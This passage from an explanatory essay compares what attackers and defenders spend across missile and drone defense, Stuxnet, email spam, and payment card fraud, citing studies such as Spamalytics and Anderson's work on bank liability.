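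Even then, more money would not protect all of these companies. If each security dollar at a disorganized company accomplished only a quarter as much, the first extra dollar would reduce expected losses by just one dollar, and under the model extra spending would not be worthwhile even at a 40 percent risk. Some of these companies can benefit from Google's security spending by running their services on its infrastructure, although Google will not patch software that a customer wrote itself. To protect that software, a company first has to learn what it is running, as Equifax's auditors advised, before a larger budget can help much.

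## The price of attack and defense in missiles, drones, roadside bombs and Stuxnet

Company records seldom show what an attack cost the attacker. Military costs are better documented, because governments publish the prices of their own weapons and analysts estimate the prices of the enemy's. Dividing the defender's cost by the attacker's gives the cost-exchange ratio. When a $2 million missile destroys a $20,000 drone, the ratio is 100, so the defender must spend a hundred times as much as the attacker to keep shooting down such drones.

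### The Nitze criterion

In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a system to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles in flight. Two years later his arms control adviser, Paul Nitze, said it should be built only if it worked, could survive an attack on itself, and was "cost effective at the margin". The last condition, now often called the Nitze criterion, means that adding defenses must cost less than adding the missiles they offset. Suppose the Soviet Union could add 100 warheads for $1 billion and the United States needed $3 billion to stop them. The defense would fail the test however rich the United States was, because the Soviet Union could cancel each improvement at a third of the price.

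Estimates of the real ratio differed widely. A Soviet source claimed that countermeasures would cost 1 to 2 percent as much as the American system. The Heritage Foundation's *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that countermeasures would cost more and work less well than critics alleged. Nobody found out who was right, because Congress ended the funding after the United States had spent billions of dollars on research. Congress had judged that a space-based defense was not feasible, survivable or cost-effective. The Soviet Union kept its ability to strike without paying for the countermeasures.

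The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) criticizes the criterion for letting cost alone rule out defenses that work and survive. It also notes that the criterion assumes the adversary knows the true cost-exchange ratio and is confident in that knowledge. A government that doubts whether its extra missiles would get through may not build them, even if they would cost less than the defenses needed to stop them. This is a fair objection to using the criterion to predict what an enemy will do, but it is weaker when the adversary is rich enough to build extra missiles as insurance.

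The dispute has returned with plans for new American defenses in space. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that enough space-based interceptors to stop one or two long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea would cost $161 billion to $542 billion over 20 years. North Korea could add a third missile for a tiny fraction of that, so the system would fail Nitze's test by a wide margin. Supporters can answer that a nuclear warhead landing on an American city would cost more than $542 billion. Both can be true because Nitze's test compares the two sides' costs and leaves out the value of what the defense protects.

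### Paying more than the attacker and still gaining

Suppose a missile that costs $1 million would do $30 million of damage if it landed. Each interceptor costs $3.9 million, has a 70 percent chance of destroying the missile, and hits or misses independently of the others.

| Interceptors fired | Chance that the missile lands | Expected damage | Damage plus interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $30 million | $30 million |
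| 1 | 30% | $9 million | $12.9 million |
| 2 | 9% | $2.7 million | $10.5 million |
| 3 | 2.7% | $0.8 million | $12.5 million |

The defender does best to fire two interceptors at each missile, although the pair costs almost eight times as much as the missile. Against 100 such missiles, the defender would spend $780 million to the attacker's $100 million and still be almost $2 billion better off than with no defense.

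Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets that cost far less than its interceptors. The Israeli missile expert Uzi Rubin has defended the expense. The Gatestone Institute, an advocacy group that favors missile defense, quotes him as saying that nursing one badly wounded person back to health could cost more than a batch of interceptors. Iron Dome also saves money by not firing at rockets that its computers predict will land on open ground.

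The argument holds only while the interceptors last. If the attacker has 300 missiles and the defender has 200 interceptors, the defender should fire one at each of 200 missiles instead of two at each of 100. On average, 160 missiles still land and do $4.8 billion of damage. A defender can also outlast an attacker who runs out of missiles first and cannot quickly build more, so stocks and production capacity matter as much as the ratio does.

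### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

The gap in spending was probably widest in the American campaign against roadside bombs. In 2006 the Pentagon created an organization to defeat them, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that Congress had given it more than $18 billion. The military also spent over $40 billion on armored trucks known as MRAPs. The Pentagon estimated that a common type of bomb cost $265 in 2009. Even 200,000 bombs at that price would have cost $53 million, less than a thousandth of what the United States spent on the organization and the trucks, though this leaves out the insurgents' labor and the lives they lost.

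The bombs still caused at least half of American combat casualties in the two wars. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared deaths in Army units before and after they received better vehicles. They found that replacing lightly protected vehicles with moderately armored ones reduced deaths in infantry units at a reasonable cost per life saved, but replacing those with MRAPs, which cost about three times as much, did not noticeably reduce deaths further. Pentagon leaders disagreed and credited MRAPs with saving many lives. The comparison is difficult because commanders tend to send the best vehicles to the most dangerous roads, which makes the vehicles look less effective than they are.

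American forces left Afghanistan in 2021 and the Taliban took the country, while the US-backed government in Iraq survived. Roadside bombs cost roughly the same in both wars, so their price cannot explain the different outcomes.

### Drones in the Red Sea and Ukraine

In late 2023 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, began firing drones and missiles at merchant ships in the Red Sea. American destroyers shot many of them down, sometimes using missiles that cost about $2 million against drones that officials estimated cost as little as $2,000. By April 2024 the Navy needed almost $1 billion to replace the munitions it had fired in the region.

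The spending made sense as protection for the destroyers. A destroyer costs about $2 billion, so a $2 million missile is worth firing if the drone has even a one in a thousand chance of destroying the ship, before counting the 300 or so people on board. The Houthis did not hit an American warship, but they succeeded in their aim of disrupting trade. Traffic through the Suez Canal fell by more than half as shipping companies sent their vessels around Africa. The United States bombed Yemen for almost two months in 2025, at a cost of more than $1 billion, and stopped after a truce that covered American ships. The Houthis sank two more merchant ships that July. The United States spent far more than the Houthis, both overall and per exchange, and protected its own ships but did not restore the trade route.

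Ukraine has reversed the ratio by using cheaper interceptors. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range drones based on the Iranian Shahed, which most estimates price at $20,000 to $50,000 each. Ukrainian companies build small, fast interceptor drones that cost roughly $2,000 to $5,000. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and half of them hit, each kill costs $6,000, about a sixth of a $35,000 Shahed's price. Radars and crews add to the defender's cost, so the true ratio is higher.

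Russia's military budget is much larger than Ukraine's own, and Russia also spends more in these exchanges. Ukraine brings down most of the drones, but Russia launched more than 50,000 in 2025, and if only a tenth got through, more than 5,000 reached their targets. Russian attacks blacked out Ukrainian cities in the winter of 2025–26, partly because the cheap interceptors cannot stop ballistic missiles, for which Ukraine needs interceptors such as the American Patriot.

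### The United States and Iran, 2026

In the war that began in February 2026, defending against Iran strained the weapons stocks of the United States, a far richer country. Iran fired missiles and drones at American bases and allies while the United States and Israel bombed Iran. By late October the United States had spent more than $47 billion, according to *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion* (Stewart, 2026). That is several times what Iran spends on its military in a normal year. The figure excludes repairs to the bases that Iran damaged, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran war has cost Pentagon more than $47B* (2026).

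A Patriot interceptor of the newest type costs $3.9 million. Small Wars Journal reports that the United States used between 1,060 and 1,430 of the 2,330 it had before the war, worth $4.1 billion to $5.6 billion. A commentary published in the first weeks of the war by RUSI, a London defense institute, described defenders firing 10 or 11 interceptors at one missile and eight Patriots at one drone. Eight Patriots cost about $31 million, nearly 900 times as much as a $35,000 drone. At the 70 percent hit rate in the table, a sixth interceptor fired at a missile would cost more than the damage it could be expected to prevent, even if the target were worth $1 billion. The commentary linked the heavy use of interceptors to damage that Iran had done to at least a dozen American and allied radars and satellite terminals, so a cheap attack on the sensors made later interceptions more expensive.

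The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, judged the air defense campaign largely successful in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*. Some attacks got through, killed or injured people and badly damaged bases, but they did not reduce American operations. The RUSI commentary had warned that the United States was a month or less from running out of THAAD interceptors, which destroy ballistic missiles high in the atmosphere or above it. After a ceasefire ended and fighting resumed, CSIS still counted about 250 THAAD interceptors, along with fewer than 1,000 Patriots.

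The shortage is more serious for other wars. Oliverio's *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) reports the loss of stocks from a CBO analysis, and CSIS considers it a risk if the United States has to fight China in the next few years. The administration requested $95 billion for munitions in the 2027 budget and another $21 billion in a supplementary request for the war, but money cannot fill the gap quickly. According to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*, the United States fired up to 290 THAAD interceptors and will not have replaced them until the second half of 2029. It also launched more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, after buying an average of 86 a year over the previous decade. In a short war, a larger budget helps only to the extent that it has already bought weapons, which fits Souva's finding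 that weapons stocks predict the results of conflicts better than broader measures of power.

Iran failed to stop the American campaign, but the campaign did not disarm Iran. Fox News' *US drains critical missile stockpiles* reported that, according to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones. We can't tell which of these failures matters more by comparing the costs of one exchange.

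### Do armed drones favor the attacker?

*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) tests whether drones have shifted the offense-defense balance toward attackers everywhere, as these cases could suggest. It covers armed drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms at takeoff, such as the American Reaper, and uses the engineering literature on radar and air defense to check three features that supposedly let them evade defenses.

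A drone's small size only slightly shortens the distance at which radar detects it. Flying slowly helps because radar operators filter out slow objects, but they can change the filter. Flying low hides a drone behind the horizon, but less effectively when the defender puts its radar on a mast, a mountain or an aircraft. Calcara and colleagues concluded that current drones of this size give no offensive advantage against a country with modern, connected air defenses. They made no firm prediction about future drones, because better sensors and computing will improve the defenses too.

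Such defenses are expensive. According to the paper, the Soviet Union spent about $30 billion on launchers for anti-aircraft missiles in the 1950s and 1960s, fifteen times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The paper's conclusion is therefore good news mostly for rich defenders. It also has little bearing on the Red Sea, Ukraine or Iran, where the attackers relied on drones weighing far less than 600 kilograms. The paper doesn't compare costs either, which matters because an air defense that can shoot down every drone it aims at may still run out of missiles.

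Drones could also help defenders. Cogan and Panda argue in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance* that Taiwan could use them to resist a Chinese invasion by wearing down the invading force and making it harder to supply. They say this depends on, among other things, cheap procurement and factories that can keep producing during a war. Taiwan would be using cheap weapons against an attacker that has to move ships and troops across a strait.

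### What Stuxnet cost

The United States and Israel used Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that spreads by itself), to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Researchers discovered it in 2010. The worm took over the equipment that controlled the plant's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and damaged many of the centrifuges. People often cite Stuxnet as proof that a few clever programmers can defeat an expensive target.

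Rebecca Slayton estimated both sides' costs in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and the defenders tens of millions. If that is right, the cost-exchange ratio was well below 1.

Skilled labor was the largest cost for both sides in Stuxnet, according to her summary in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017). The attackers needed hackers to find and exploit zero-days, and nuclear engineers who understood how to disrupt enrichment. Their greatest expense was intelligence. To wreck the centrifuges, they had to know details such as how the plant controlled the pressure inside them, and engineers usually keep such knowledge in their heads, not on a computer. Getting it requires human spies, who are expensive and run serious risks. Iran's main cost was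 the labor of the people who managed and defended its computer systems.

Other estimates of the attackers' bill vary by a factor of a hundred:

- About $10 million, from Ralph Langner, the German researcher who took the code apart, as reported in Federal News Network's *Stuxnet holds appeal as alternative weapon of war* (2011).
- About $100 million, in IBTimes UK's *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog*.
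- About $300 million over six years, in Smythe's *Cult of the Cyber Offensive*.
- $1 billion, a figure that Cluley's *Stuxnet* treats with doubt.

The estimates differ in large part because they include different things. Ten programmers paid $90,000 a year for four years would cost $3.6 million, so an estimate that leaves out the spies and the testing can be very low even if its arithmetic is correct.

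The benefit is disputed too. Langner thought Stuxnet had set Iran back two years. Smythe puts the delay at one to two years, with 984 centrifuges shut down, but says Iran may have made up the lost production by overworking the rest. Slayton estimates a delay of less than three months. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* found that inspectors' reports implied much more damage than Iran's president admitted.

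Slayton argues for comparing each side's benefit minus its cost, not just the two sides' costs. She estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year, far more than either spent on Stuxnet. At that value, even a three-month delay could be worth up to $2.5 billion to the attackers, several times what they paid. An attack can therefore cost more than the defense and still be worth the money. But she also writes that Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's resolve to enrich uranium and spurred it to develop its own cyber operations.

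The next attacker may not have to spend as much as Stuxnet's did. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) relates Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. An attacker who did not mind being noticed could skip that expense. Slayton also limits her conclusion to physical damage and agrees that breaking into an information network can be cheap, as it was for CL0P.

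### Secret costs and striking cases

Brandon Valeriano objected in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace* (2017) that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, an enormous operation against an isolated plant whose protection was rather cheap. Slayton answered in her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that influential cases, such as the Cuban missile crisis, deserve study even if they are not typical. That justifies studying Stuxnet but not treating it as a guide to the average cyberattack. Slayton herself holds that the offense-defense balance exists only for particular operations between particular adversaries.

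Slayton also describes her figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts and dead ends, which are part of the cost. Valeriano suggested that war games could supply the missing probabilities. Slayton had asked an organizer of the National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many attempts a successful breach took, and learned that nobody counted because recording attempts would distract the people making them.

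Secrecy also makes military costs hard to estimate. CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, an estimate of what the first 100 hours of the Iran war cost the United States, had to rely on partial Pentagon releases. Anadolu Agency, a Turkish news organization, estimated $5.82 billion for the opening phase by including lost equipment, according to FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026). Iran's costs are much less certain, so any ratio of the two sides' costs is rough.

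Extreme cases also get the most attention. A warship that fires a $2 million missile at a $2,000 drone makes the news, while one that jams the drone's signal or shoots it down with a gun usually does not. Suppose a navy stops 90 drones with gunfire at $10,000 each and 10 with $2 million missiles. Its average cost is $209,000 per drone, about a tenth of the price of a missile. Attacks that a defense deters leave no record, so the accounts show what the defense cost but not the damage it prevented.

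## Email spam

Computer scientists have infiltrated spam operations and counted their sales, so we know more about spammers' income than about the costs of most military and cyber attacks. Defenders outspend spammers by a wide margin, and most spam now fails to reach anyone's inbox, though the higher spending may not be the reason.

### What spam costs and what it earns

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, and put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise at about $200 million, a hundredth as much.

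The cost estimate has two parts, according to Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012): the time people lose to spam that gets past filters, and the cost of anti-spam technology. If deleting a message takes five seconds and the reader's time is worth $25 an hour, each message costs about 3.5 cents, and 900 million messages a day would cost about $11 billion a year. Digitopoly gives the number of messages as 900,000 a day, which is almost certainly a slip, because that many would cost only about $11 million a year.

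The revenue estimate relies on research that monitored the spammers' business, including *Show Me the Money* by Kanich, Weaver and colleagues. The researchers used the order numbers that online shops give their customers. If a researcher places an order on March 1 and receives number 50,100, then places another on March 31 and receives number 53,100, the shop took about 3,000 orders that month. Multiplying that by the average price gives the shop's sales. Some orders fail because a bank declines the card, so the result is closer to a ceiling. The $200 million estimate is also rough, and Digitopoly puts spammers' income at around $300 million instead.

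The hundred-to-one ratio includes readers' lost time, which is damage rather than defense spending, so it does not compare the two sides' budgets. But the anti-spam industry was worth several billion dollars a year, and spammers cannot spend more than they earn for long. Even if defenders spent only $2 billion a year, they outspent the spammers at least ten to one. Rao and Reiley say the damage would be much higher without firms' investment in anti-spam technology.

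### Counting sales from inside a botnet

Most spam came from botnets, networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm, in which worker computers sent the spam and other infected computers, called proxies, passed them the operators' instructions. The researchers ran eight proxies and changed the links in the instructions so that people who clicked on the spam reached a harmless copy of the spammers' pharmacy site. The copy showed an error message at checkout, and the researchers counted each attempt to pay as a sale.

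| Stage of the pharmacy campaign, spring 2008 | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347.6 million | 100% |
| Messages that mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 0.000008% |

The Storm botnet had to send about 12 million messages for each sale. The 28 orders placed over 26 days were worth $2,731.88. The researchers' proxies handled roughly 1.5 percent of the botnet, so the researchers estimated that the whole campaign earned about $7,000 a day and would earn $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. Spammers typically worked on commission for an online shop, so the botnet's owners would have kept about half.

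With only 28 sales, chance alone could have put the count anywhere from about 19 to about 40, and Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns. Still, a spammer who paid the going price of a bit under $80 per million messages would have lost money on this campaign, spending more than $25,000 to keep about $1,370. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners probably advertised the pharmacy themselves, and that their main cost was the labor of two or three good programmers.

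### Why filters work so well

Users of a large email provider share a spam filter, so when some of them mark a message as spam, the filter learns to block similar messages for everyone else. Spammers have to send millions of messages to make a sale, which gives the filter millions of chances to detect the campaign.

Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to Storm's mailing lists to see which messages got past spam filters. Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. The researchers' university department used a commercial filter that let through about one in 760, nearly twenty times Gmail's rate, though its settings were slightly more permissive than the default. Many small mail domains appeared to have no effective protection.

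Blacklists of infected computers let organizations share the work of defense. Of the roughly 41,000 worker computers that reported on their deliveries, 81 percent appeared on one widely used blacklist. Most were on it before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest were added within an hour and a half of receiving orders.

A small improvement in a filter can cut a large part of a spammer's income. A filter that blocks 99.95 percent of spam instead of 99.9 percent lets through half as many messages, so the spammer makes about half as many sales. The botnet study could not measure the share of messages that filters blocked across all providers. Suppose it was 99.9 percent when Storm's owners earned $1.75 million a year after the shop's share, and that three programmers cost them $300,000.

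| Share of spam blocked | Messages reaching the inbox, per million | Owners' income per year | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | $1,750,000 | $1,450,000 |
| 99.95% | 500 | $875,000 | $575,000 |
| 99.98% | 200 | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| 99.99% | 100 | $175,000 | −$125,000 |

The last step of a hundredth of a percentage point turns a profit into a loss. A spammer with higher costs would start losing money sooner. If it paid $3.50 per million messages, a steep discount on the going price, and earned the $3.93 per million that the botnet study implies, an 11 percent fall in deliveries would eliminate its profit.

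Spammers can respond to better filters by sending more. Botnets grew partly because blacklists made it useless to send spam from a few fixed machines, and one estimate put total spam at over 120 billion messages a day by 2008. Higher volume does not fully make up for a better filter, because it also exposes more infected computers to the blacklists. But the number of messages sent can rise while filters improve, so spam's share of email is a poor measure of who is winning.

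Each spam message that gets through also does little harm. If one message in 15,000 reaches a Gmail user, that user loses a few seconds and the spammer probably sells nothing. Defenders can therefore tolerate some failures, and their efforts add up, so spending more in total than spammers should help them.

### McColo and the return of spam

Defenders have also attacked the spammers' equipment. In November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a California hosting company, after the journalist Brian Krebs contacted them with evidence that it hosted the control servers of several of the largest botnets. Worldwide spam fell by about two-thirds within a day or so. By the spring of 2009, it had returned to roughly its earlier level.

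The botnets recovered because hosting is cheap and plentiful. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) found that spammers could choose from thousands of hosting companies. For as little as $30 a month, they could rent a server from a company that ignored complaints, and for $5 to $10 they could buy a thousand infected computers in Asia. The paper's data, collected almost two years after the shutdown, still included spam from Rustock and Mega-D, two botnets that had used McColo.

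### Following the money to the banks

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a choke point, a service that many spammers needed and could not easily replace. From August to October 2010, they collected almost a billion web addresses from spam and traced the sites that sold medicines, copies of luxury goods and pirated software. They placed more than 100 orders and recorded which bank received the money. Only 13 banks handled the payments for the 76 purchases with full records. Three banks served the sites advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam for these goods.

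| What defenders could take away | How concentrated it was | How easily spammers could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One Russian registrar had almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains | Often under $1 each in bulk, and switching registrars was easy |
| Web hosting | One Romanian provider hosted over 10% of the web servers | New servers on demand, at low cost |
| Banks that accept card payments | Three banks covered over 95% | Days or weeks, with setup fees and background checks |

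Four months later, many of the shops were still using the same banks. Most shops that had switched were using another bank already on the list, and only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on such a list. With a few test purchases, investigators could update the list faster than a shop could find a new bank. The researchers called this "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

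Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. In June 2011, Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk, required banks that signed up new high-risk internet merchants to have at least $100 million in capital, and raised its fines. Brand owners could buy a counterfeit online and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank and demanded that it act.

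In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues spent two years following 40 sales programs that paid spammers and other advertisers, along with the programs' banks. They found that a focused campaign had severely reduced credit card sales of counterfeit software. A less careful campaign against pharmacies did less damage, though some programs closed, some turned to riskier ways of taking payment and some completed fewer orders. A participant in a spammers' forum complained that Visa was doing them severe harm.

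Losing a bank was expensive because banks that accept high-risk merchants commonly hold back 10 percent of the merchants' revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A program with sales of $2 million a month could have $1.2 million in the bank's hands and lose all of it. McCoy and colleagues contrast this with a suspended domain name, which a spammer can replace in minutes for a few dollars.

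McCoy and colleagues observed real campaigns instead of assigning them at random, so their results may partly reflect other events that affected spammers in the same period. SpamIt, a large program that paid spammers to advertise pharmacies, closed in the fall of 2010, and Microsoft shut down Rustock in March 2011. The difference between software and pharmacies is more persuasive evidence, because both faced the same card networks and suffered more where brand owners pursued them more carefully.

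Neither result depended much on the size of the defenders' budget. Levchenko and colleagues spent no more than $277 at any one program, and McColo's providers only had to disconnect a customer. Action against the banks did more lasting damage because banks were hard to replace. It also depended on the card networks' power over their member banks, which money alone could not buy. The method would not work against criminals who collect payment in cryptocurrency, as ransomware gangs do.

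### Has AI helped spammers?

The security company Symantec counted almost nine in ten emails as spam in 2010. Kaspersky, another security company, counted a little under half in 2024 and 2025. The two companies see different mail and count it differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, but a provider can only count the spam that it or its users recognize.

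Spammers have adopted AI quickly. The email security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI wrote about half of the spam it had detected by April 2025. These messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes than human-written spam, but did not use more urgent language.

Barracuda examined messages that it had already identified as spam, so the rise in AI writing does not show that more spam reaches the inbox. AI's effect on delivery may be modest, because a blacklist blocks a message based on the computer that sent it, regardless of its text. Spammers had also automated their wording long before AI. In 2008, Storm already generated a different version of each message to confuse filters that compare texts. AI should help most against filters that look for clumsy language, and it may make the messages that arrive more convincing.

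Defenders use language models too. Google reported in 2024 that a model it had trained on spam, phishing and malicious software blocked 20 percent more spam than before. If the filter had been letting through one spam message in a thousand, even a much smaller improvement could matter to spammers with thin margins. So far AI has changed what spam looks like, but there is no good evidence that it has raised the share that gets delivered.

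### Outside the inbox

The advertisers in McCoy and colleagues' study earned a commission on each sale, typically about 40 percent for medicines, regardless of how the customer arrived. They could bring in buyers through search engines and social networks as well as email, so a better email filter made email less profitable without putting them out of business.

Google (2015) described defense against this kind of abuse as an arms race, in which criminals adapt or find systems that are still vulnerable. It studied how criminals registered accounts in bulk, and made Google accounts 30 to 40 percent more expensive on the black market. A similar effort at Twitter had a shorter effect. Researchers spent about $5,000 on 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers, learned to recognize them, and helped Twitter suspend millions. Immediately afterward, 90 percent of the new accounts they bought arrived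 already suspended. Two weeks later the share was 50 percent, and the sellers had not raised their prices.

Text messages and phone calls are harder to filter than email. Phone companies cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, and a caller can reach a person before a filter has any content to check. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, more than five times the 2020 figure. That is evidence of a shift between channels, but not that email spammers moved to texting. Many text scammers were never in the pill trade, and criminals might have taken up texting even if email had stayed unprotected.

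## Payment fraud and scams

Like email providers, banks face many small attacks, so they can measure their losses. But banks can sometimes make the customer pay for those losses, which email providers can't do. In the best-known comparison of bank security, which covers cash-machine fraud around 1990, the banks that spent more suffered more fraud.

### Who pays for the loss

American banks spent less on security than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands but suffered much less fraud, according to Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). A US court had ruled in *Judd v. Citibank* that a bank could not simply claim its machines were infallible, because no customer could prove otherwise. American banks then had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was lying. In the other three countries, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, and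 Anderson wrote that banks there became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud.

The evidence on spending is thin. *Liability and Computer Security* (Anderson, 1994) compares banks' equipment, not their budgets. British banks protected PINs with special hardware, while most American banks encrypted them in ordinary software. The comparison leaves out the cameras that American banks also paid for at cash machines in risky areas.

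The fraud figures are uncertain too, because British banks turned complaints away instead of counting them. Anderson recounts in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that a British minister put errors at two in every three million withdrawals. During a lawsuit the official figure rose in steps to one in 34,000, and Anderson's own guess was one in 10,000. At a billion withdrawals a year, those rates give about 700 to 100,000 bad withdrawals.

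The mechanism is still convincing. Suppose a security measure costs a bank $1 million a year and prevents $4 million of fraud. A bank that bears all the losses gains $3 million by buying it. A bank that passes 90 percent of the losses to customers saves only $400,000, so it does better without the measure. It may prefer to spend the $1 million on equipment that helps it win disputes. The two banks would then have equal security budgets but very different amounts of fraud. Anderson thought that British banks bought their PIN hardware largely so that they could point to it when customers complained.

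Refusing refunds also hid the fraud from the banks themselves. *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (TaoSecurity, 2007) suggests that British bank staff became lazy because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously. American banks worried less about dishonest customers than British banks expected, and false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year.

### Chip cards in Britain

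Chip cards offer a better test of whether security spending stops fraud or only moves it. A thief can copy a card's magnetic stripe, but a chip produces a new code for each payment, so a copy is useless. The chip protects payments in person but not purchases online or by phone. If it only moved fraud, losses should have fallen in shops and risen online.

British banks introduced chip cards with PINs between 2003 and 2006. The table combines industry figures from Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, with loss rates from MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* and data from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, which represents British banks.

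| Losses on UK cards | 2004 | 2008 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | £129.7m | £169.8m | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Lost or stolen cards | £114.4m | £54.1m | £96.3m | £109.8m |
| Card not present (online, phone, mail) | £150.8m | £328.4m | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| All card fraud per £100 spent | 14p | 12p | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Counterfeiting rose at first because criminals copied British cards and used them in countries without chips. Fraud abroad on UK cards grew by 77 percent in 2007, to £207.6 million, with more in the United States than in any other country, according to FashionCapital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* (2008). Counterfeiting collapsed as other countries adopted chips. Losses from counterfeiting were £47.6 million in 2010, according to PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*, and have stayed below £5 million a year since 2021.

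In the first four years, combined losses on counterfeit, lost and stolen cards fell by only £20 million, while losses on payments made without the physical card rose by £178 million. Anderson compared the chip to a bulldozer driven across the landscape of fraud, "diverting flows of wickedness but not damming them". That was a fair description at the time, although some of the online increase would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more.

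The loss rate shows that defenders later stopped a good deal of fraud as well as moving it. If criminals had still been taking 14p per £100 in 2025, card losses would have been about £1.5 billion instead of £595 million. Chips do not account for the whole difference, because banks also improved their detection software and began asking online shoppers for one-time passcodes.

### Chip cards in the United States

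American card networks moved to chip cards later and used liability to push shops to accept them. From October 1, 2015, shops without chip terminals had to pay for counterfeit fraud on chip cards, which card issuers had paid for until then. Gerdes, Greene and Liu (2018) report in *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* that, from 2015 to 2016, the chip's share of in-person card spending rose from 3 percent to 26 percent, in-person fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion, and remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

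Card spending also grew, so the totals exaggerate how much fraud moved from in-person to remote payments. If both loss rates had stayed at their 2015 levels, in-person fraud in 2016 would have been about $0.9 billion higher and remote fraud about $0.8 billion lower. By this estimate, roughly nine-tenths of the savings on in-person fraud reappeared as remote fraud within a year. That is probably too high, because remote fraud may have been growing for other reasons. The overall loss rate fell only from 13.55 to 13.46 cents per $100.

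Over a longer period, the American version of the chip looks less effective. By 2022, shops read the chip in nearly 90 percent of in-person spending on ordinary debit cards. Yet Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, found that counterfeit losses on debit payments over networks such as Visa and Mastercard were 9.0 cents per $100 in 2015 and 9.1 cents in 2021. In France and Australia the figure was about 0.1 cents. Many countries require a PIN with the chip, but these American networks accepted a signature instead and stopped requiring even that in 2018. Smaller American networks, which grew out of cash-machine networks and traditionally use PINs, had counterfeit losses of only 1.7 cents per $100 in 2021. Criminals can also damage a counterfeit card's chip so that the terminal reads the magnetic stripe instead.

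Card issuers, which could require a PIN, bore 59.8 percent of debit fraud losses in 2011 but 28.3 percent in 2023, according to Hello Banker's summary of Federal Reserve data. Merchants' share rose to 49.9 percent over that period, and cardholders' share rose from under 2 percent to 21.8 percent. This fits Anderson's argument, but it does not prove that issuers left out PINs because they bore less of the loss. They may also have feared that customers would find PINs a nuisance and use a rival's card.

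### What cybercrime costs

Anderson wrote two surveys of the whole field, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012) and *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), with criminologists and other computer scientists. The surveys separate what criminals earn from what victims lose and what everyone spends on defense. If a thief uses a stolen card to buy a £500 phone and sells it for £200, the criminal's revenue is £200 and the direct loss is £500. The victim may also stop shopping online, which is an indirect loss, and the bank's fraud department is a defense cost.

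Clayton (2020), a co-author of both surveys, summarized the results per person per year. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars, and older frauds that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars. Purely online crime cost about 10 cents, while defense cost about $100, a thousand times as much, though it also protects against the other kinds of crime. The 2019 survey gave much the same result as the first.

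Both surveys concluded that society should spend less on anticipating cybercrime, through antivirus software and firewalls, and more on responding to it. Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, quotes the second survey's criticism that governments are particularly bad at prosecuting people who run the infrastructure other criminals use. Arresting the owner of a network of infected machines protects everyone the network would have attacked, while antivirus software protects only the computer it runs on.

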